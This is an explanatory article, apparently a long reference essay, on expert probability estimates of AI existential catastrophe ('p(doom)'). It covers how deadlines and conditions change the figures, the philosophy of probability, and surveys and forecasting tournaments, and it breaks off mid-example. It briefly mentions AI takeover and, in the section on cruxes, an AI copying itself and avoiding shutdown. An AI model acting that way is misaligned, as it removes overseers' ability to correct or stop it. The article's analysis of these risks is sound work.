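# Expert probability estimates of AI existential risk: what they rest on, whether they can be checked, and how to combine them

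## What are people estimating when they give a probability that AI will end humanity?

People who build, study or sell artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes estimate the probability that it will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. This estimate is informally called p(doom), with p for probability. By 2023 the term was common enough in Silicon Valley for the New York Times to write about it (Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check these estimates against past cases. Published estimates range from zero to 99.99%.

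These estimates reached general news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human goals, replied on 9 September. Hubinger agreed that AI might kill every human: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces both posts. Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low but worried about later systems that might improve themselves, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

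The same day, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable". He added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", which *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes with approval. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), Hinton also said in the interview that it would be silly to say 1%, and that his estimate of when the disaster might come had shortened from 30–50 years to 10–20, and then to perhaps ten or less.

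Some other speakers are far from 10%. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told CBS in September that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, gives no number, but he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10 to 25%. Amodei's figure is for "a catastrophic outcome", which need not be extinction.

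Some of these figures are bounds rather than estimates. Hubinger's "more than 10%" could mean he privately believes 11% or 60%. Shendruk's table lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at "more than 0%", which rules out only zero.

### Event, deadline and condition

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction, found that many experts forecast too vaguely for anyone to hold them to account. The remedy, as Harford describes it, is to tie the forecast to an objective measure and set a deadline. A forecast about AI risk also needs to state the conditions under which it applies. Publicly stated estimates differ in their measures, deadlines and conditions.

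These estimates refer to different events. Hubinger means that every human dies. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, wrote of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people might survive. Forecasting studies often ask about a global catastrophe, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within a set period, usually five years.

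Extinction is an extreme case of both loss of control and mass death, so a consistent person cannot think it more likely than either. But loss of control and mass death can each happen without the other. An AI could take power permanently without killing anyone, and an engineered pandemic could kill a billion people but leave the survivors free to rebuild. Converting a person's probability of an AI takeover into a probability of mass death therefore requires further assumptions.

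The same person may also give the same probability for different events. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton gave about 10% in 2023 for AI having catastrophic consequences for humanity. His 10% in September 2026 was for AI killing everyone.

Deadlines have a simple rule: for the same event, a later deadline can only raise the probability or leave it where it was. How much it raises it depends on how the risk is spread over time. Suppose the risk is a constant *q* per year. The chance that the event happens within *n* years is then

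1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ,

because (1 − *q*)ⁿ is the chance of getting through all *n* years. With *q* at 1%, that gives 9.6% over ten years, about 21% over the 24 years from 2026 to 2050, and about 52% over the 74 years to 2100. Somebody with one fixed opinion about the yearly risk could truthfully answer 10%, 21% or 52%. (Few people think the yearly risk is constant, which makes the conversion harder still.)

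Huang's estimate is zero by 2030 and Hubinger's is 10% by 2036, so the two are consistent if all of Hubinger's risk falls between those years. The two men plainly disagree, but a reader can't infer that from their numbers alone.

News reports can change the deadline attached to an estimate. Shendruk restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", perhaps following Coxon's "end of the decade". If the risk were constant, 10% over ten years would be about 4% by the end of 2030, so the earlier deadline more than doubles the yearly risk. Hinton has also given different deadlines, suggesting a window of ten years or less and, a month later, telling the Guardian 10 to 20% over the next few decades. According to 凤凰网's report on that interview, Hinton explained that the number was not a prediction but a way to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, and added that nobody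 would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

Estimates also differ in what they assume. Some are unconditional, so they cover every way the future might go, including those in which governments stop AI development or safety research succeeds. Others assume that somebody builds a very advanced AI, or that developers make no further effort at safety. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional claim. A reader who accepted it could still give a low unconditional probability because they expect nobody to build such an AI. The mathematician Timothy Gowers discusses the book in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), and remarks in passing that a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is not an extreme position in some circles.

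The arithmetic that links the two kinds of figure is short. Write *D* for the disaster and *B* for the building of superhuman AI before the deadline. Then

P(*D*) = P(*B*) × P(*D* given *B*) + P(not *B*) × P(*D* given not *B*).

If the disaster cannot happen without superhuman AI, the last term is zero. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that such AI will be built, and a 90% chance that it would then kill everyone, arrives at 45%. Someone who is sure it will be built, and thinks there is a 45% chance that it would kill everyone, also arrives at 45%. New evidence about whether a treaty against building it will hold would change only the first person's estimate.

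People who repeat an estimate sometimes drop its conditions or add new ones. Maxwell introduces Hubinger's figure as the chance of disaster "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger's post doesn't include that condition.

### Ten per cent and fifty per cent from the same speaker

Christiano gave several numbers in November 2026, and two of them look irreconcilable. One put the risk of AI takeover next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The other, reported a day later, put the three-year odds near 50% if labs fail (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*).

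The two estimates cover different periods, one year and three years. At a constant 10% per year, the formula above gives about 27% over three years, which explains roughly half the gap between 10% and 50%. Two things could explain the rest. Christiano may expect the yearly risk to grow as the systems become more capable. The 50% also assumes that the AI companies fail to take proactive steps, a condition EconoTimes attaches only to the three-year figure. As an invented example, suppose the companies are as likely as not to take those steps, and the three-year risk would be 10% if they did. The unconditional three-year risk would then be half of 50% plus half of 10%, or 30%, which is close to the 27% from the constant yearly rate.

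A third number from the same weeks concerns a different event. In *Paul Christiano*, the page for a podcast interview, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano gives a 1 in 3 chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows the work down. This is a forecast of a capability, which a system might have and never use, so we would expect a lower figure for an actual takeover.

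Some estimates still conflict after differences in wording are accounted for. Harford cites the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone by 2036 above 10%, so his estimate for a billion deaths by 2050 must also be above 10%.

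### Terms for talking about the numbers

A probability runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Odds express the same thing as the ratio of the chance that an event happens to the chance that it does not, so a probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 50% is 1 to 1. For small probabilities the two numbers are nearly equal, but near certainty they differ greatly. A probability of 99% is odds of 99 to 1, while Yampolskiy's 99.99% is 9,999 to 1, so an increase of less than one percentage point raises the odds about a hundredfold.

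A subjective probability is a degree of belief expressed as a number. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if it rains tomorrow, and you would be equally willing to buy or sell it for £30. Your subjective probability of rain is then 30%, whether you based it on a weather model or on looking at the sky. Every p(doom) is a subjective probability. According to Scribner, Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that people who give such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling".

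The mean and median of many people's answers can differ widely. The mean is the sum divided by the number of answers, and the median is the middle answer when they are listed in order. Suppose five people give 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 90%. The median is 2%, but the mean is 19.6%, which is higher than four of the five answers. If the last person's answer rose from 90% to 99.99%, the mean would rise by about two percentage points and the median would not change. Surveys about AI extinction tend to produce skewed answers like these, bunched at one end with a long tail towards the other.

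To avoid relying on intuition alone, forecasters often start with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to guide the estimate. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. If 20 of the last 100 restaurants to open in a city closed within a year, the base rate is 20%, which is a reasonable first guess for the next restaurant. But if three of the six that opened on the same street closed within a year, the base rate for that narrower class is 50%. Both rates are correct, so the forecaster has to decide which class to use.

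Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of 200 events and about 20 occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If 50 occur, the estimates were too low. Testing calibration requires many resolved questions (ones whose outcomes are known). One is not enough, because an event with a 10% chance sometimes happens.

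A superforecaster is a generalist whom researchers have selected for an accurate record on short-run questions. A candidate might have answered hundreds of questions about elections, prices and treaties, most of them settled within about a year, and ranked near the top for accuracy. Superforecasters don't need knowledge of any particular subject. They are usually contrasted with domain experts, who are chosen for that knowledge, such as machine-learning researchers asked about AI, and who may have no forecasting record.

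### Meaning, checking and combining

Disputes about p(doom) tend to confuse three questions. One is whether a single person's number means anything. Hubinger's "more than 10%" might be a claim about the world, a report of how Hubinger feels, or a warning, which is the purpose Hinton describes for giving a figure.

A forecaster's probability can express a definite belief and still be hard to check. If everyone dies, nobody remains to score the forecast. If people are still here in 2036, that is the outcome forecasters at 10% and at 1% both thought most likely. Evidence about which of them had better judgement has to come largely from elsewhere, such as their answers to questions that do resolve.

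Averaging many people's estimates improves on a single estimate when their errors point in different directions and partly cancel. But it doesn't reduce errors that everyone shares, and people who read the same arguments and talk to the same colleagues may well share some. The estimates must also be of the same event. Christiano's 10% is for an AI takeover within a year and Huang's zero is for the end of the world by 2030, so their average, 5%, is not the probability of either event.

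## Can an event that happens at most once have a probability?

Whether one person's 10% means anything depends on what a probability is, and philosophers and statisticians have disagreed about that for more than a century. Many have held that a probability is a frequency. If they are right, human extinction caused by AI doesn't have a probability, because it can happen at most once.

### Frequencies and tendencies

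The Victorian logician John Venn, discussing the proportion of boys and girls among births, wrote that "probability is nothing but that proportion". On this definition, if 51% of the babies born in a country are boys, the probability of a boy is 51%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains that the definition runs into trouble when the count is small. If a coin is tossed only once, the proportion of heads is 1 or 0, so the probability of heads must also be 1 or 0, even if the coin is fair. Humanity will likewise invent advanced AI only once, so on Venn's definition the probability of extinction will turn out to have been 1 or 0, and everyone who gave 10% will have been wrong.

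The mathematician Richard von Mises replaced the actual count with an imaginary one. For von Mises, a probability is the value at which the frequency would settle in an infinite sequence of trials. It must also settle at the same value in any subsequence that a gambler could pick out without knowing the results in advance. This deals with small counts, but it leaves the single case without a probability, and von Mises accepted that. The phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". By the same reasoning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it has no meaning for a million people either, since a million is also a finite number. A critic who dismisses p(doom) on these grounds should be ready to dismiss life insurers' mortality tables too. (Frequencies also change with the class in which one counts, which for AI is a large problem in itself.)

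Karl Popper wanted a theory of probability that covers single events, such as the decay of one radium atom, which physicists give a 50% chance of happening within 1,600 years. In 1957 he proposed that such a probability is a propensity, a physical tendency of a situation to produce a result. At first he meant the tendency of a repeatable experiment to produce a certain frequency in the long run, which does not apply to an event that nobody can repeat. In a 1990 work, he treated propensities as properties of the whole physical situation. If that is right, the world today could have a definite propensity to end in an AI catastrophe, and Hubinger's "more than 10%" could be a good or a bad estimate of it.

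A propensity is hard to measure when the event can happen at most once. Physicists can count the decays in a lump of radium because it contains many identical atoms, but there is only one Earth to observe. In *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter (2024) considers propensities, such as his own chance of having a heart attack in the next ten years, practically unverifiable. He argues that anyone can check a forecast temperature with a thermometer, but there is no "probability-ometer" for a 70% chance of rain. He sets quantum physics aside and makes exceptions for roulette wheels, shuffled cards, gases and genetic inheritance, where it may be reasonable to speak of "the" probability. In economics, climate science and the analysis of catastrophes, he thinks probabilities express people's own uncertainty and there is no true value to estimate.

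### Probability as a degree of belief

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently worked out this last idea in the late 1920s. On their theory, two reasonable people with the same evidence may have different probabilities for the same event. De Finetti later summed it up as "probability does not exist". *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "Probability Does Not Exist"* (Costa, 2026) argues that he was denying only that probability is an objective property of the world, though readers often think he was denying probability itself. On this view, Hubinger and Huang each have a probability for AI extinction, although the event has no objective probability.

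Ramsey proposed to measure a degree of belief by how far the person is prepared to act on it, and the simplest action to measure is a bet. He did not think a degree of belief was a feeling, since people often feel nothing about the things they are surest of. In *The subjective theory*, the philosopher Donald Gillies gives the example that when he cuts a slice of bread, he firmly believes it will nourish and not poison him, but feels nothing in particular.

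In the procedure Gillies describes, a person names a price for a ticket, like the earlier one on tomorrow's rain, before learning whether they will have to buy it or sell it, so they have no reason to name a price other than the one they think fair. De Finetti asked his students for such prices on Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in. All the prices were personal opinions, but the porter, who knew more about football than anyone else there, nearly always did best.

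### The sure-loss argument

One reason personal opinions should obey the laws of probability is that betting on opinions that break them can guarantee a loss. Suppose somebody pays 40 for a ticket worth 100 if *A* happens, and 70 for a ticket worth 100 if it does not. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they spend 110 to get back 100 and lose 10 whatever happens. The prices correspond to probabilities of 40% and 70%, which add up to 110%. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that a person's betting prices are safe from a sure loss exactly when they obey the laws of probability, and they called such prices coherent.

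This has some force for estimates of AI risk. Imagine a forecaster who gives 10% to AI killing everyone by 2050 and 5% to AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by the same date. At those prices the forecaster would buy a ticket on extinction for 10 and sell one on mass death for 5, and so start 5 down. If everyone dies, the two payments of 100 cancel. If many die but not all, the forecaster also owes 100. If neither happens, the 5 is still gone. (Nobody could collect on extinction, of course, so the bet only tests whether the two opinions fit together.)

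But the argument only concerns whether a person's opinions are consistent with each other. Yampolskiy's 99.99% and Huang's zero are both coherent if each man gives the remaining probability to the alternative. Vaden Masrani, a podcast host and critic of p(doom), makes this point by quoting the physicist David Wallace in *Probabilities Without Measurements*. Decision theory doesn't rule out wanting to jump into an alligator pit. It only requires that a person who prefers the alligator pit to the beach, and the beach to a snake pit, also prefers the alligator pit to the snake pit.

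Coherence improves accuracy a little. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set closer to the truth whatever happens. The distance from the truth can be measured by counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, squaring the gap between each probability and the truth, and adding the squares. If a forecaster gives 40% to *A* and 70% to not-*A*, the total error is 0.85 if *A* happens and 0.25 if it does not. Changing the probabilities to 35% and 65% lowers these errors to 0.845 and 0.245. But a forecaster cannot use the laws of probability to choose among coherent sets, and some have much larger errors. Probabilities of 99% and 1% are also coherent, and their error is 1.96 if *A* does not happen.

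### When past cases count

Most people would choose their probabilities by looking at what has happened before. De Finetti used exchangeability to explain how a purely personal probability can depend on observed frequencies. A person regards a series of events as exchangeable if the probability they give to a set of results doesn't depend on the order. With three coin tosses, for example, they give the same probability to heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads.

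De Finetti proved that anyone who thinks this way about a series that could go on indefinitely must reason as if each toss had the same fixed but unknown chance of heads, *θ*, and as if they had a spread of opinion about its value. After *h* heads and *t* tails, their confidence in each value of *θ* is proportional to

*θ*ʰ × (1 − *θ*)ᵗ × their earlier confidence in that value.

As the tosses accumulate, this usually concentrates their opinion around the observed frequency. Someone who begins with every value of *θ* equally likely and then sees ten heads in a row should give heads on the next toss a probability of 11/12, or about 92%. But someone who was certain from the start that the coin was fair will stay at 50%.

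However, no evidence forces anyone to regard two cases as alike. In *De Finetti's Gambit*, Schwarz (2025) imagines two scientists who see the same radium atoms decay but differ in which cases they treat as alike. One concludes that the half-life is 42 seconds and the other that it is 42 years. The usual reply is that people with different starting opinions tend to converge as they see more of the same data, and that only very odd starting opinions would leave the second scientist at 42 years. This reply is reassuring for radium, but there are no data on AI catastrophes that could make people's opinions converge.

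Past technologies are therefore evidence about AI only for someone who regards them as similar to AI. The blogger Scott Alexander (2024) takes a middle position in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that we have a reason to start with a low probability, because most technologies don't destroy the world, but that we shouldn't treat AI as a typical technology, because it is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts. Two people who know the same history can coherently give very different probabilities if one sees AI as another machine and the other sees it as a rival species.

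### Knight, Popper and the demand for measurements

The economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for chances that people can measure, either by reasoning about something symmetrical, such as a die, or by counting past cases. A champagne maker, for example, loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting and can treat the loss as a cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unlike earlier ones for a count to be any guide, which he thought was typical of business decisions. AI extinction is a case of uncertainty. John Kay, in *So you think you know the odds* (2005), warns that people often apply probability models to problems too poorly defined for them, but adds that ignoring probability altogether is also a sure way to make mistakes.

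A follower of Ramsey can accept Knight's distinction and still give a number. Alexander asks for the probability of heads with a fair coin, with a coin that is biased in an unknown direction, and with some process that may not be a coin at all and whose two outcomes he has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. The answer is 50% each time, because 50% expresses the balance between the outcomes and leaves open how much the speaker knows. A listener who wants to know that can ask. The difference becomes visible when evidence arrives: ten heads in a row leave the first 50% where it was but should move the second a long way. (Some theorists would give a range instead of a single number in the second case.)

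Masrani goes further, arguing that the laws of probability help people learn about the world only when the numbers are based on a dataset, and that subjective probabilities let people keep calculating without one. He also uses Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history, because it is strongly influenced by the growth of knowledge and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. Masrani extends this argument to probabilities, which he says would have to be spread over events that nobody can yet describe, and explicitly applies it to a 10% estimate of existential catastrophe from AI.

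Popper's argument proves less than Masrani needs. A patent office can't know what next year's inventions will be, but it can forecast the number of applications quite well. Masrani also exempts conditional predictions, so the argument wouldn't rule out "if anyone builds it, everyone dies." His demand for measurements still stands, because a forecaster of AI extinction has nothing comparable to the patent office's years of past applications.

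Masrani's alternative, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, is to propose ideas, criticise them, and act on whichever survives best. His podcast co-host Ben Chugg, in *All of ben_chugg's Comments + Replies*, would also rather evaluate an argument directly than rely on its author's forecasting record. One of Masrani's correspondents made the good objection that it seems reckless to ignore the second-best explanation if it implies serious danger. Masrani replied that nobody gets a better theory by averaging quantum mechanics with general relativity. But people who buy fire insurance think their house probably won't burn down and pay in case it does, which doesn't require averaging theories. To decide what the insurance is worth, they need some idea of how likely a fire is.

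### Alexander's defence

Alexander's simplest argument is that people already make such judgements in words, and that numbers are clearer. A space agency might act differently if the chance of reaching Mars by 2050 were 5% instead of 25%, and "unlikely" could mean either. Spiegelhalter gives an example with more serious consequences, the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. American military planners had given it a 30% chance of success, but the report that reached President Kennedy called this "a fair chance".

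The record of people who forecast one-off events for a living matters more. Alexander argues that when Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, that number has advantages that 38% would lack. It is well calibrated, and an oil trader who relied on the team's numbers would do better over the years than one who guessed. If somebody still insists that 17% is not really a probability, Alexander is content to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way. He puts the chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 at 20%.

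This is a fairly good answer to von Mises. Each impeachment is unique, but a forecaster gives a probability of 17% to many different events, and we can count how many of them happened. Spiegelhalter's favourite definition of probability, which he takes from a wartime paper by Alan Turing, can be read this way, with repeated judgements in place of repeated events.

Alexander is less convincing when he says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should give a probability of 50%, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Extinction gets 50% if the only alternative is survival, but 33% if survival is split into survival with human control and survival without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same problem with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The chance that a cube's side is under half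 a foot is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on whether one treats equal ranges of length, face area or volume as equally likely. The defence depends little on this claim, because Alexander thinks that everyone does know something relevant.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities. They object on empirical grounds to using estimates of AI existential risk in public policy. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting thousands of small impacts and extrapolating to the large ones that nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor find no past cases similar enough to AI to count and no theory from which to calculate, so they call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They also don't think a forecaster's good record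 on other questions makes the estimates more reliable. If an accurate election forecaster announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, Narayanan and Kapoor would not change their minds about aliens.

Samotsvety's record shows that forecasters can estimate the probabilities of unique events well. That record supports their estimates of AI extinction only if a forecaster's 10% on AI is the same sort of judgement as their 10% on an election. Alexander says probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about Mars or impeachment.

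### When a report of 10% carries information

Suppose a listener's own probability of catastrophe is 2%, and an expert then says 10%. The report gives the listener reason to worry more only if the expert would be more likely to say it in a world heading for catastrophe than in a world that is not. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

P(expert says 10%, given catastrophe) ÷ P(expert says 10%, given no catastrophe).

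By Bayes' theorem, the listener's new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

Consider 1,000 possible worlds that fit everything the listener knows, of which 20 are heading for catastrophe and 980 are not. Suppose first that the expert says 10% because they are pessimistic by temperament or because their colleagues say it, and would say it in 30% of the worlds of either kind. The listener then hears 10% in 6 of the worlds heading for catastrophe and 294 of the others. The probability of catastrophe given the report is 6 out of 300, or 2%, the same as before the report. The report carries no information because the expert is equally likely to make it in either kind of world, which makes the ratio 1.

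Now suppose the expert has seen test results that tend to look worse when the danger is real, and would say 10% in 60% of the doomed worlds but only 20% of the safe ones. The listener then hears 10% in 12 doomed worlds and 196 safe ones, so the listener's probability of doom becomes 12 out of 208, or about 5.8%. The expert is three times as likely to say 10% in a doomed world as in a safe one, so the odds of doom triple from 1:49 to 3:49.

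The listener has moved towards the expert's figure without reaching it. Adopting the 10% outright, as most of us do when a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, would require a ratio of about 5.4, or 111 for someone who started at 0.1%.

An expert's report of 10% can also lower the listener's estimate. If the listener thinks an expert in a doomed world would probably say 50% or more, a report of 10% may be more likely in a safe world than in a doomed one. If it is a third as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one, the listener's estimate falls from 2% to about 0.7%.

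This partly answers Masrani, who asks anyone who relies on experts why they don't listen to theologians who study the end of the world. The theologians would probably give much the same warnings whether or not advanced AI was dangerous, so the ratio is close to 1. The same may be true of an AI researcher's estimate. Hinton has said that he gives a figure to convey how serious the matter is, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that in the AI safety community a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment. People could give estimates for either reason even if AI was safe. The ratio is also closer to 1 for a listener who has already studied the expert's evidence. Alexander treats an expert's probability as a pointer to the arguments behind it, and someone who has already followed those arguments learns less from the probability.

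Anyone can estimate the ratio for election forecasters by comparing how often they said 10% before events that happened with how often they said it before events that did not. No such record exists for extinction, so listeners have to judge the ratio themselves. Hubinger works at Anthropic and may know of results that outsiders haven't seen, which is a reason to put the ratio above 1. A listener who thinks Hubinger would have written the same post in a safe world should stay at 2%.

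## What have surveys and tournaments found, and how far does the wording decide the answer?

A single expert's estimate of 10% may reflect the expert's temperament more than anything about AI. Surveys and forecasting tournaments give dozens or thousands of people the same question in the same words, which makes it clearer which event and deadline their answers refer to. Researchers can also vary the wording to see whether the answers change.

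### The 5% from AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. About half (1,321) gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

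The other half answered one of two narrower questions. One was only about disasters caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the other only about the next 100 years. Part of an event can't be more probable than the whole, so neither group should have given a higher figure than the people asked the general question. But AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says in its *FAQ* responding to critics that the medians for the three versions were either 5% or 10%. The general version's median was 5%, so a narrower version had the higher one.

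Each person saw only one version of the question, chosen at random, so nobody contradicted themselves. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. But the 2022 survey also had a median of 10% on one question and 5% on the others.

AI Impacts finds it reassuring that the answers were so close. Respondents also estimated the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", and the median was again 5%, as in 2016. So the result doesn't depend on a single phrase. But if questions about different events and periods all get 5% or 10%, many respondents may be using a small round number to mean "unlikely but serious", without considering the particular event.

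AI Impacts also acknowledges it can't tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments, and AI researchers often seem more worried about those than about extinction.

### The people who did not answer

The survey team wrote to about 20,000 people, and about 15% took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions were asked from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected particularly to questions that asked respondents to assume somebody will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. The three extinction questions don't include that assumption, but if many sceptics declined for the same reason, those who took part would be more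 worried than the field as a whole.

People who dropped out partway could hardly have changed the result. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. AI Impacts considers the worst case, in which the missing 5% were the least worried and another 5% skipped the extinction question for the same reason. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

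The 85% of invited researchers who never started the survey are a bigger problem. If all of them would have answered below 5%, only about 7% of the people invited would put the risk at 5% or more. That is an extreme case, and AI Impacts gives several reasons to think the bias is small. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia replied less often than average, but their median answers were higher, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall figure.

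AI Impacts also analyzed respondents who had given those social effects little or very little thought. Their median was 5% too, so the headline figure was not produced by people with a strong prior interest in AI risk. But this also makes the figure less informative. The survey's example of "very little" thought was "I can't remember thinking about this", and someone who has never thought about a danger would probably give the same number whether or not it was real. The more interesting answers came from respondents who had thought about it a lot, and their numbers were similar or somewhat higher.

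AI Impacts rightly argues that the survey disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, but it doesn't present the 5% as a reliable forecast. It repeated the survey in 2024 but had not released the results when it published the *FAQ*.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and concluded that it was not the existential threat (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%. The finding is compatible with the probability estimates from other surveys, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

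*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe, because someone who puts the risk at 1% may think that justifies stopping, while someone who puts it at 10% may think the benefits are worth it.

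### Experts against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, took participants far longer than a survey, which takes about 15 minutes to fill in. The 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war or biological threats. Over four stages, they made forecasts alone and then in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to change each other's minds, with bonuses for being persuasive.

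Most of the medians in this table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion below it. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
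| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

In percentage points, the experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI. But the experts' figure for extinction by nuclear war was also more than seven times the superforecasters' figure, nearly the same ratio as for AI. People who gave higher numbers for AI also tended to give higher numbers for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from a general difference in how readily people believe that humanity could die out.

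The disagreement also grows with the severity of the event. The experts' estimate is about twice the superforecasters' for a catastrophe and six times theirs for extinction. Many superforecasters evidently thought a disaster killing hundreds of millions of people would still very probably leave survivors.

About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated human extinction as a priority. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). The 3% is therefore the median estimate among experts who were willing to spend months writing about human extinction, and AI experts in general might give a different figure.

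Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Some later gave practical reasons in comments under the announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. Another doubted that comment threads, in which people reply hours or days apart, suited such complicated subjects. The lack of agreement might therefore reflect only a poor format.

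### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group: 11 participants who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

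At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. The Institute found that each group could summarise the other's position well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

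The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Most will have an answer by 2030. One of the best is whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find that an AI can, for example, copy itself without help and avoid shutdown. The Institute expects the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

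That sounds feeble, but there is a mathematical reason to expect small effects. A consistent person's probability today is the average of what it would be after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. As an invented example, suppose a concerned participant at 20% would move to 22% after a yes and 12% after a no, and thinks a yes is 80% likely. The average is

0.8 × 22% + 0.2 × 12% = 20%.

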